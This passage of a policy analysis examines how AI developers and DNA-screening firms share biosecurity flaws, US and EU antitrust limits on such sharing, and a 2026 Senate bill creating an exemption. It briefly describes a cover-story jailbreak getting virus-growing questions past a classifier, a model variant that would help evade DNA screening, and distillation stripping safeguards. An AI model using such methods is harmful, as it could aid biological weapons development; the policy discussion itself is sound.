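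Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that keep their function but differ enough to escape the upgraded software. This is reassuring because it addresses the main gap in the original study, but the evidence is not fully independent, since Wittmann is also an author of the laboratory study.

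The repair will become less effective if design tools become able to make working proteins that look nothing like natural ones. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a 2026 paper, argues that screening should predict what a protein does regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins as the easiest case. It argues that this is possible because functional proteins have to obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn. Wittmann and colleagues agree that such screening is needed but report that no system is ready for use. They think current design tools mostly cannot produce proteins different enough to require one.

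Other experts doubt that biosecurity should rely so heavily on order screening. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, said that protections should go directly into AI protein design tools. Wittmann favours several lines of defence but is sceptical of controls on the models themselves, because a tool that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one. Nobody can tell by looking whether a new protein is dangerous, in the way that an image generator's operator can recognise a forbidden picture. Drew Endy of Stanford objected more broadly that concern about software flaws could distract from the larger threat of secret state weapons programmes.

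### Why rival AI developers would find this harder

Microsoft had little to lose by reporting this flaw, because it had used freely available design tools to find it in other companies' software and had no product of its own to withdraw. A developer that tells competitors about a biological jailbreak in its own model has to admit that its safeguards failed.

The DNA manufacturers were in a position more like that of AI developers, since Diggans described the consortium's members as companies that might be "diehard competitors". Cooperation was probably easier because they shared the weakness. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi observe in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that flaws in screening tools tend to appear in several products at once. When every product fails, no company looks much worse than the rest, whereas a warning about a jailbreak that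 works on only one AI model singles out that model's developer.

Screening firms could also measure their progress by running the same variants through the old and new software. AI developers can replay a known jailbreak, but it is harder to test whether a new classifier will stop future ones. Manufacturers also have the advantage that a protein design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, so an order is a natural place to check.

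The timetable would also be too slow for AI developers, whose models change within months. Wittmann and Alexanian hope others will move faster now that they have an example to follow.

A permanent channel for reporting flaws in screening might help. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which maintains a shared definition of the sequences that screening should catch, has had to coordinate responses to several possible flaws, including this one. Alexanian and colleagues report that it has drawn up data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice and is setting up a standing group to connect responsible testers with the makers of screening tools. Alexanian also wants AI developers to be able to warn the people who must respond to a discovery before publishing it. Such a group could use warnings like SecureBio's finding that an early GPT-6.2 Astra variant would help evade screening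 software, because the makers of that software would need them as much as OpenAI's competitors would.

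## Antitrust law and the exchange of safety information between competitors

If OpenAI warns Google about a flaw in a model's biology safeguards, it is privately sharing information with a competitor. Under US antitrust law, such an exchange can be illegal even if the companies have no other agreement. The lawyers worked on antitrust compliance, among other things, before the Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025.

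### When an exchange of information is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A company that decides by itself to raise a price or delay a product does not violate Section 1, because there is no agreement. Companies that violate it can face criminal fines, and anyone who lost money as a result can sue for three times the loss.

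Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning automatically, and the American law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and output restrictions among them. Once a court finds that rivals made such an agreement, it does not consider whether they had good reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They compare the level of competition with and without the agreement, and weigh any harm against benefits such as better products.

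Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. Enforcers worry about these exchanges because they can have the same effect as price fixing, even without an agreement on price. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both want to sell AI services to a large bank. Neither knows what the other will offer, so each bids lower to avoid being undercut. If they tell each other their current quotes, neither has to bid lower than necessary.

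In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, who shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States, told one another on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The Supreme Court found an antitrust violation even though the companies had not agreed to charge the same prices and each could stop answering at any time. A few sellers dominated the market and competed mainly on price, and the Court concluded that the exchanges had kept prices within a narrow range.

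In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Supreme Court held that their criminal convictions could not stand, because the trial judge had let the jury presume intent from the effect on prices. It also observed that exchanging price data "does not invariably have anticompetitive effects", and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most in judging those effects.

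*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) applied this approach to pay. Fourteen oil and petrochemical companies had allegedly shared detailed salary data about their professional staff. A federal appeals court revived an employee's dismissed lawsuit, so it decided only that such an exchange could be illegal. The court saw warning signs in her allegations that the data were current and specific to each company, that the companies met to discuss them, and that employees, who could have used the figures to bargain for higher pay, never saw them.

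The Forum's channel has some of the same warning signs. Its six members include most of the leading American developers, and they exchange recent, nonpublic information about individual companies' products. Secrecy helps keep dangerous information from spreading, but it would count against the companies in an antitrust case.

The best antitrust defence for developers that share biological threat information is its subject matter. Google learns nothing about OpenAI's prices from a prompt that gets past a biology classifier, and no customer could use the prompt to negotiate a discount. Reports about capabilities are harder to defend. If a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model has suddenly become good at virology, they also learn roughly how advanced the model is and that a release may be near. Release plans are competitively sensitive information, which antitrust lawyers tell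 companies to leave out of such reports because exchanging it with rivals can weaken competition. The term also covers facts about prices, costs and customers.

### What the enforcers have promised

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. Their clearest reassurance to companies is the joint *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, issued in April 2014. The agencies said they would consider an exchange's purpose, the nature of the information and the likely effect on competition. Companies usually share cyber threat information to protect networks. The information is technical (the digital fingerprint of a virus, for example) and does little to help anyone raise prices. The agencies therefore concluded that properly designed sharing should not raise antitrust concerns, unless companies were using it as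 a cover to fix prices or divide up markets.

This reasoning fits a biology jailbreak well. A prompt is about as technical as a computer virus's fingerprint, and the purpose of sharing it is also protective. But the agencies' promise covers only cyber threats. They cited a definition of a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to unauthorised access to, manipulation of, or damage to an information system. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to grow a dangerous virus threatens other people but leaves the computers working normally.

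The Frontier Model Forum defines threats in language similar to that of the cyber rules, which may explain why its definition fits a hacker better than a customer who openly asks for help with a pathogen. Lawyers may have borrowed the wording to get the benefit of those rules, but the Forum has not explained its choice.

Even for cyber threats, the FTC and DOJ policy statement provides no liability protection or safe harbour, according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). It describes how the two agencies intend to use their discretion. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although courts may find the agencies' views persuasive, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq.

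A company that wants a more specific answer can describe its plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department wrote one for the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that wanted energy companies to exchange information on security practices and weaknesses. The department was satisfied partly because the participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or "future product innovation". The Forum's members would have trouble promising not to discuss future products, since a report on what an unreleased model can do partly describes one.

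The CyberPoint letter of 2014 concerned TruSTAR, a platform where companies would report cyberattacks and work on solutions. According to the Department of Justice, members could submit reports anonymously and had to agree beforehand not to share competitively sensitive information. The department concluded that the platform was unlikely to help competitors coordinate, but reserved the right to sue if that proved wrong. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve in a group of six. A report about a classifier that blocks most biology research, for example, would probably make the other members think of Claude Fable.

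These letters can also be withdrawn. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department withdrew one it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. The department noted that a letter describes its intentions only on the date it is written. But the procedure is available again, and Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) reports that a senior official announced its return on 8 July.

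The Frontier Model Forum has not announced that it has requested a business review letter from the Justice Department. A request could reveal details of its information-sharing agreement, which it keeps private, because the department makes the request and its reply public. The department later releases the supporting documents too, unless it accepts a reason for keeping them confidential.

### The missing guidelines

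The 2014 statement relies on general guidelines for collaboration between competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article by aicentral, points out that the withdrawal left companies without a framework for assessing their risk. The Forum announced its agreement less than four months after the withdrawal, so its lawyers did much of their work under guidelines that were no longer in effect when the companies signed.

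The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. The main one covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. A group containing Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have struggled to qualify, so losing the zone probably changed little for the Forum. The guidelines' explanation of how the agencies judge exchanges of information was more useful to its members. The 2014 statement quotes that explanation at length, and the court decisions it is based on still apply. A Justice Department official still referred to the statement in September 2026.

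In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, proposed protecting research collaborations with up to 25% of a market, a limit that might still be too low to cover the Forum's members. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July. In November most of the antitrust experts on the Chamber's panel still said that guidance on AI safety cooperation would help.

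### What Congress has protected

Congress can go further than the agencies by passing a statute that exempts particular conduct from antitrust liability. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for private companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The act also limits their liability for sharing, exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information disclosure, and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The act does not permit price fixing or exchanges of prices, customer lists, or plans for future competition.

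The act's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which it defines as a measure that protects an information system or the information in it. A biology classifier protects people outside the system from what the model might tell them, so the act could cover a biology jailbreak only on a generous reading that counts the classifier as a security control. The act would easily cover a jailbreak that stole a model's weights, but not a report that a model gives expert advice on a virus.

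The act may also expire. It was due to end on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that these extensions and occasional lapses make it hard for companies to plan. A further extension runs until 11 December 2026. If the act lapses again, information already shared will stay protected, but new messages will not.

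The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to Congress in November to support the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill would also add a definition of AI, but none of the changes MeriTalk describes would cover biological misuse. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October.

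The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers weaker protection, but it isn't limited to cybersecurity. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the participants also notify the agencies of their project within 90 days, a plaintiff who wins can generally recover only actual losses, not triple that amount. The agencies then publish a notice that names the participants and describes the project in general terms. Joint research includes collecting and exchanging research information in any field, so Forum members who built a set of biology test questions together could probably register the work.

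Registration would give less protection to the other information shared through the channel. A warning that someone is using a particular jailbreak is not obviously research, nor is a list of suspicious accounts. The act also excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their products. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial. The Forum has not said whether its members have registered anything.

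### The rule in Europe

All six members also do business in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices", meaning coordination that falls short of an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that in March the acting head of the European Commission's competition department, discussing pricing algorithms, said officials need not prove a formal agreement if they can show a concerted practice or an exchange of information.

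The European Court of Justice presumes that a company that receives a competitor's sensitive information and stays in the market will take it into account. Suppose a safety engineer at Anthropic mentions in a jailbreak report that the next Claude model will be a month late. Google could be liable if it read the message and said nothing, even though it never asked about release dates. It could reduce that risk by objecting in writing and keeping the message away from the people who plan its releases. European law has no general exemption like the American one for sharing cyber threat information, but companies can defend an agreement by showing that it produces benefits that consumers share and restricts competition no more than necessary.

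### How the Forum's design answers these rules

The agreement's three categories leave out prices, costs and ordinary customer information, and its nine permitted uses all concern safety or security. The limit on use is a good argument that the exchange does not harm competition. If Google may use a shared jailbreak only to test and protect its own models, the exchange gives it little help in setting prices.

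According to the Frontier Model Forum, members' lawyers worked on the agreement and sharing is voluntary, both of which also help. Review by lawyers does not make an exchange legal, but it helps the companies argue that they took antitrust law seriously. Voluntary sharing lets each company decide what to send. An agreement that required members to report every new capability would be riskier, because it would give them a running account of one another's progress.

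The public descriptions leave out much of what a lawyer would check first. They do not show whether members promise to leave prices and release dates out of their messages, as TruSTAR's members had to, or whether a lawyer reads each message before it is sent. They also do not show whether a capability report may name an unreleased model, or whether the people who receive it may also work on commercial plans. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, noted that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear.

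The companies may well have dealt with all of this, since their lawyers would know the 2014 statement and the CyberPoint letter. But outsiders can assess only the design that the Forum has published, and under the rule of reason, the legality of an exchange depends on the actual messages.

### A biology jailbreak

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a long cover story gets questions about growing a virus past Claude Fable's classifier. It sends Google the prompt and a description of its fix, and Google repairs a similar weakness in Gemini. This exchange seems unlikely to harm competition, because customers get two safer products and both companies still set their own prices and release dates. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the companies would probably win.

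The antitrust risk would grow if the developers also agreed on how their models should behave. If Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse all questions about growing viruses, vaccine researchers could no longer turn to the more permissive of the two. The agreement would make the companies' products worse for some customers, and a researcher could reasonably ask a court whether such a broad refusal was necessary.

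The Forum's documents on how models should respond to dual-use prompts therefore carry more antitrust risk than an exchange of jailbreaks. They are probably safe if each company is free to ignore the advice, but the legal question is more serious if members have promised to follow it. The documents are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

### Customers suspected of copying a model

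The information exchange that publicly tested the antitrust rules was about protecting AI models. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model from its outputs. They wanted to detect the copying, identify who was responsible and stop it. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

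The companies had been complaining about distillation for some time. In February, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief that month called *Adversarial Distillation*.

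Meserole told Congress that copying a model is a safety problem because the copy lacks the original's safeguards. A developer may spend months teaching its model to refuse questions about pathogens, but a copy trained on millions of the model's other answers may never learn to refuse them. Most Chinese models are also open-weight, so no company can monitor or ban people who run them privately. If a copied model has learned enough biology to help with a weapon, stopping the copying reduces the risk.

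The objection to a joint effort against unauthorised distillation is that it also protects the companies' revenue. Copied models are often cheaper and can take customers from the original developers. Hindustan Times cited an unnamed person who said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. The companies would therefore have a commercial reason to work together even if every copied model refused to discuss pathogens. They also had not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so it is hard to say how much the effort improves safety.

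Both arguments can be right, and US antitrust law does not require a pure motive. *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) suggests that the companies have a reasonable defence. Builders had contracts to buy cement at a fixed price for particular jobs, and when the market price rose, some ordered more than the jobs needed. The manufacturers shared details of these contracts to catch them. The Supreme Court allowed it because sellers may exchange information to protect themselves from fraud, and in *Container* it distinguished the cement case on this ground. Opening thousands of accounts under false names to copy Claude looks a lot like the builders' fraud.

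But the suspected copiers are competitors as well as customers. If the three companies agreed to cut off anyone on a shared list, DeepSeek could call it a boycott by established firms against a cheaper rival. A US court might have little sympathy for DeepSeek, but more for an American start-up that ran millions of automated queries for an honest research project, was listed by mistake and lost access to three leading models in a week. The safer arrangement is to share technical signs of copying, such as patterns of requests and the internet addresses they come from, and let each company investigate its own accounts and decide for itself whom to ban.

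Existing protections cover this exchange better than they cover the jailbreak, though imperfectly. Signs of mass fake accounts resemble the cyber threat information in the 2014 statement. The 2015 act might also apply, but it does not permit companies to exchange customer lists. Its definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and copying a model through accounts the copier pays for may be little more than a breach of contract.

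People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that the exchange was limited because companies were unsure what existing antitrust guidance let them share. The companies had a commercial interest in this claim, since clearer rules could help them stop the copying, but their caution is still some evidence that legal uncertainty holds back useful warnings. Companies have less money at stake in a warning about a customer who seems to want a biological weapon, so the same uncertainty could easily deter them from sending one.

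### An agreed release date

Suppose that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a model nearly ready that could significantly help novices make a known virus. They agree not to release these models before 1 March, so that they all have time to improve their safeguards. The agreement might well be good for public safety, but it carries the most antitrust risk of these exchanges. Customers would wait longer for better products, and no company would have to worry that a rival would release first.

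Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as an output restriction. If the court found that the agreement's only purpose was to limit output, the agreement would be illegal per se, and the firm thinks a safety justification probably would not save it. The companies would argue that the delay was a necessary part of a real joint safety project. If the court agreed, it would apply the rule of reason instead.

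A safety justification might not be enough to defend an exchange of information between competitors, because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price for a project, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs effects on competition, and the association was arguing for less competition.

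Antitrust lawyers disagree about how the law applies to safety cooperation between competitors. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and several thought the ordinary rules could handle genuine safety cooperation. But one argued that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

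On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate limits on the pace of AI development and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Neither the 2014 statement nor the 2015 act would protect an agreed date, and the research act excludes agreements that restrict marketing.

Each company can still decide on its own to delay a release. If SecureBio's finding about the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant had reached Google through the Forum, Google could have tested its own next model and postponed it without telling anyone. But if Google and Anthropic both postponed releases within days of the same warning, a plaintiff would suggest that they had agreed to. The Forum's messages would be important evidence, and a company that had kept release dates out of them would be in a much better position.

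Companies could also agree on a safety test instead of a date, and each would release its model when it passed. One member of the Chamber's panel thought a standards organisation could arrange this under existing law. But aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can meet it. If the three companies wrote a biology test that only a large laboratory could afford to run, a smaller developer with an equally safe model might have to wait longer than any of them.

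## The 2026 proposal for an antitrust exemption covering biological threats

In 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, proposed a bill to remove much of this legal uncertainty. It would create an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about several dangers of AI, including biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models. The bill would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit AI, and most of the public argument has been about that provision.

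### What the bill would protect

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill, would let any two or more "non-Federal entities" share information or assistance about a covered risk. The term "non-Federal entity" comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, where it includes companies, non-profits, and state and local governments but not foreign powers. SecureBio and xAI could therefore use the exemption, as could members of the Forum.

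The bill lists six kinds of risk, and one is AI's potential to "substantially facilitate" the development or use of a biological weapon. A jailbreak that extracts expert advice on a virus would qualify because the advice could help someone develop such a weapon, even if the jailbreak damaged no computer. The 2014 policy statement and the 2015 act, which concern threats to information systems, do not clearly cover that case. Makers of DNA screening software could probably also use the exemption to share information about toxins redesigned by AI.

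The sharing exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. Unlike the 2015 act, the bill does not rule out exchanges of customer lists or of plans for future competition. That could help with biological warnings, since a company that warns a rival about a banned user names a customer, and a report about an unreleased model contains information about a future product.

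The bill would require companies to share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which it defines as letting no more than an insubstantial part of the action serve other purposes. The recipient would have to use the information for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If Anthropic sent Google a biology jailbreak, for example, Google would lose its protection by letting the message circulate freely among the people who plan its releases. The Forum's published rules limit what members may do with shared information but don't mention such controls.

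A company that wanted the exemption would have to show in court that it more likely than not met the conditions. The exemption would therefore be a defence against a lawsuit, and a rival could still sue.

For agreements to delay or limit AI, the bill also requires companies to first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

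| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | None | Written notice before the agreement takes effect |
| Government approval | None | None |
| Express exclusion of price fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |
| What the public can see | Only what companies choose to publish | Only what companies choose to publish; notices are exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
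| Expiry date | None | None |

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the bill's text applies that list only to the sharing exemption. This gap may not matter much for prices, because companies that used a delay as cover for price fixing would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. It matters more for boycotts, because three companies that agreed to refuse service to a suspected attacker could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI to reduce a biological risk.

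In the agreement described earlier, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold back until 1 March models that could help novices make a virus. Under the bill, they could send their notice on a Monday and begin the delay on Tuesday. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them, but if the companies proved their good faith and their purpose, he would have to show that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. He could argue, for example, that it would let Chinese developers catch up, but he could not win by showing that hospitals would wait longer for a better product, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

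The companies might struggle to prove their purpose, though. If Google's model were two months behind the others, the delay would protect the public and save Google from launching after its competitors. A court would have to decide whether that commercial benefit was insubstantial. Sharing a jailbreak would pass this test much more easily, because the jailbreak has little commercial value to the recipient beyond a safer product.

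The bill's protection for delays expanded between June and July. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the earlier version in the House. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate strategies for a delay, while the July bill protects the agreements to delay themselves. Latta's version also required notice to both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and either could remove the protection by determining that the companies were not acting in good faith. The July bill gives the FTC no role and leaves that decision to a court.

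### What the government would and would not learn

Companies that shared biological threat information under the bill would not have to tell any agency. The Forum's channel could continue as it does now, with governments outside it by default.

The bill allows the government to use notices of delay "solely" for deciding whether to seek an injunction. On a literal reading, an antitrust lawyer who learned from a notice that three unreleased models could help novices make a virus could not warn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or health officials. The companies could tell those agencies themselves, and most would probably want to, but the bill does not require it.

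The exemption also leaves other legal obstacles in place. It does not change privacy law, so Company A would still hesitate to send Company B the name of a banned user. European competition law would still apply. The virologist who signed a bug bounty's non-disclosure agreement still could not disclose her jailbreak. Unlike the 2015 act, the bill does not limit companies' liability for sharing or preserve legal privilege, so a plaintiff could still demand a company's messages in a lawsuit about harm from its model.

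### What happened to it in the defence bill

Banks and Schiff first tried to attach their proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Legislators often add unrelated measures to this bill because Congress treats it as one it has to pass. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), which also prints the amendments submitted that day, shows that they submitted theirs on 13 July and that it was "ordered to lie on the table". This meant that senators could take it up later but had neither accepted nor rejected it.

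A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, as Democrats objected to President Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's summary of the technology provisions in that version does not mention an antitrust exemption. Banks and Schiff introduced their exemption as a separate bill on 23 July, with Latta and the California Democrat George Whitesides as partners in the House.

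In September, two news reports said the exemption was in the defence bill. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report, which cited one person familiar with the matter, that the proposal had been added to the bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The headline's "sought" is weaker than "secured", and the public record shows only an amendment awaiting action. The senators may have had a private understanding with the bill's drafters, which could change before the text is final.

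Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that Congress was still negotiating that text in November, while trade associations lobbied against a restriction on defence firms' share buybacks. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman urged negotiators to drop three proposals on chip exports and keep the bill to military matters. An antitrust exemption for AI companies would be hard to defend against the same argument.

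As of early December, Congress did not appear to have passed the final bill, and it was not publicly known whether the exemption was still in it. If negotiators leave it out, the separate bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Schiff would then be in the majority.

A different bipartisan proposal avoids antitrust law. According to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, its sponsors want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to help companies counter foreign distillation and to bring industry together on cyber defence. That would address the threat the senators discuss most, but not biological misuse.

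### The argument over slowing down

The exemption drew little public opposition until Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months and wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

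The proposal's best argument is that no company can solve the problem alone. Suppose all three leading developers would rather spend six more months on biology safeguards. If Anthropic waits by itself, its customers move to OpenAI and Google, which still release unready models. Each company therefore releases its model, though all of them would have preferred to wait. An agreement to wait would fix this, but a court might treat it as a restriction of output, which can be illegal however good the motive, and only the government can remove that risk.

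OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to contradict Amodei a few days later. He said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. But Asianet Newsable reported that the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or stop development. Both could be right, since the existing talks could be legal even if a joint slowdown might not be.

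FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the most pointed reply to Amodei's proposal, though he did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion. He said that when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the regulations would protect them from new competitors. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Koenig reported that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, a broader request than Amodei had described.

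Ferguson makes a good point about combining an agreement to slow down with regulation. If only the leading companies agreed to slow down, smaller developers would catch up, so the agreement alone would do little to protect the leaders' position. If regulation also held smaller developers back, the leaders could keep their position while spending less on competing. Customers would lose the benefits of that competition. In August, Ferguson called it "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

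Smaller firms made a similar argument. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that some lawmakers and regulators also worried about strengthening the largest companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership.

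Amodei's supporters could answer that the Banks–Schiff bill has protections against this, including the notice and the possibility of an injunction. Those would catch a crude scheme to raise prices, but they would be less useful against a sincere agreement that also benefits the leading companies, because the Attorney General could not rely on the harm to competition when seeking an injunction. A government that believed a slowdown was necessary could order one itself, so that the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a private deal. Several of Amodei's critics would probably prefer that, but it would take longer than an agreement between three chief executives.

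### Which objections apply to sharing a warning

The debate would be clearer if both sides argued separately about sharing information and cooperating on delays. The bill's supporters defend it mainly with examples of sharing. The announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), opens with foreign companies that copy American models, and Schiff described the solution as "increased information-sharing". The announcement also mentions the bill's protection for delays, but almost none of the supporters it quotes argue for that protection.

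Several antitrust experts answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by pointing to the agencies' statement on cybersecurity information, The Indian Express reported. That statement is a good reason to think a company may legally send a rival a technical warning, but it doesn't cover three companies agreeing on a release date. Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan, who led the Antitrust Division and the FTC under President Biden, also say that existing law suffices. They are probably right about sharing information on a biology jailbreak, but an agreed delay is harder to fit within existing law because it could violate the rule against restricting output.

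The U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in November asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, so it has the same limit. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, which is evidence against the bill's protection for delays, but they might have answered differently if asked about a warning that a classifier had failed.

The risk of entrenching large developers is real but smaller when companies only share information. Cohere does not lose customers when Google repairs Gemini, but it could fall behind on safety if the leading developers exchanged jailbreaks and test questions among themselves and a regulator then expected everyone to meet the resulting standard. The bill lets small companies share but doesn't require large ones to include them. Congress could make the exemption conditional on admitting any qualified developer. But sharing with more developers would make a working biology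 jailbreak more likely to leak, so a sensible condition might cover only repaired flaws and general warnings.

There is a reasonable case for the sharing exemption even if current law probably allows the exchange. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. A lawyer who thinks a company has a 95% chance of winning a case may still advise it not to share the information. Schnabel runs the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, also supports it. She accepted that sharing between rivals can create competition risk but thought the exemption "well crafted" to minimise it. Her support is stronger evidence for the bill than that of Google, which also endorsed it and would benefit from it. Neither OpenAI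 nor Anthropic appeared on Schiff's list of endorsers in July.

### Has antitrust law stopped any biological warnings?

Nobody has publicly identified a biological warning that a company withheld because of antitrust law. The supporters quoted in the two senators' announcements mention biological weapons several times, but none describes such a case. The best public evidence that antitrust law limits what companies share is still the April report about distillation, in which people familiar with the Forum's exchange said legal uncertainty limited it.

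The Forum says its members have shared vulnerabilities and jailbreaks since 2025 under current law, and Lehane says safety talks can go ahead without a waiver. Antitrust law evidently does not stop all sharing, but it may stop some, and the public would not know about messages that lawyers blocked. The Forum took about a year to negotiate its agreement, partly because of antitrust law, and other companies may have learned late, or never, about flaws that developers found during that year.

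The effect probably varies with the type of message. Capability reports carry more antitrust risk than reports of repaired jailbreaks, so developers are most likely to have held them back. Capability reports would also give other developers the most time to prepare.

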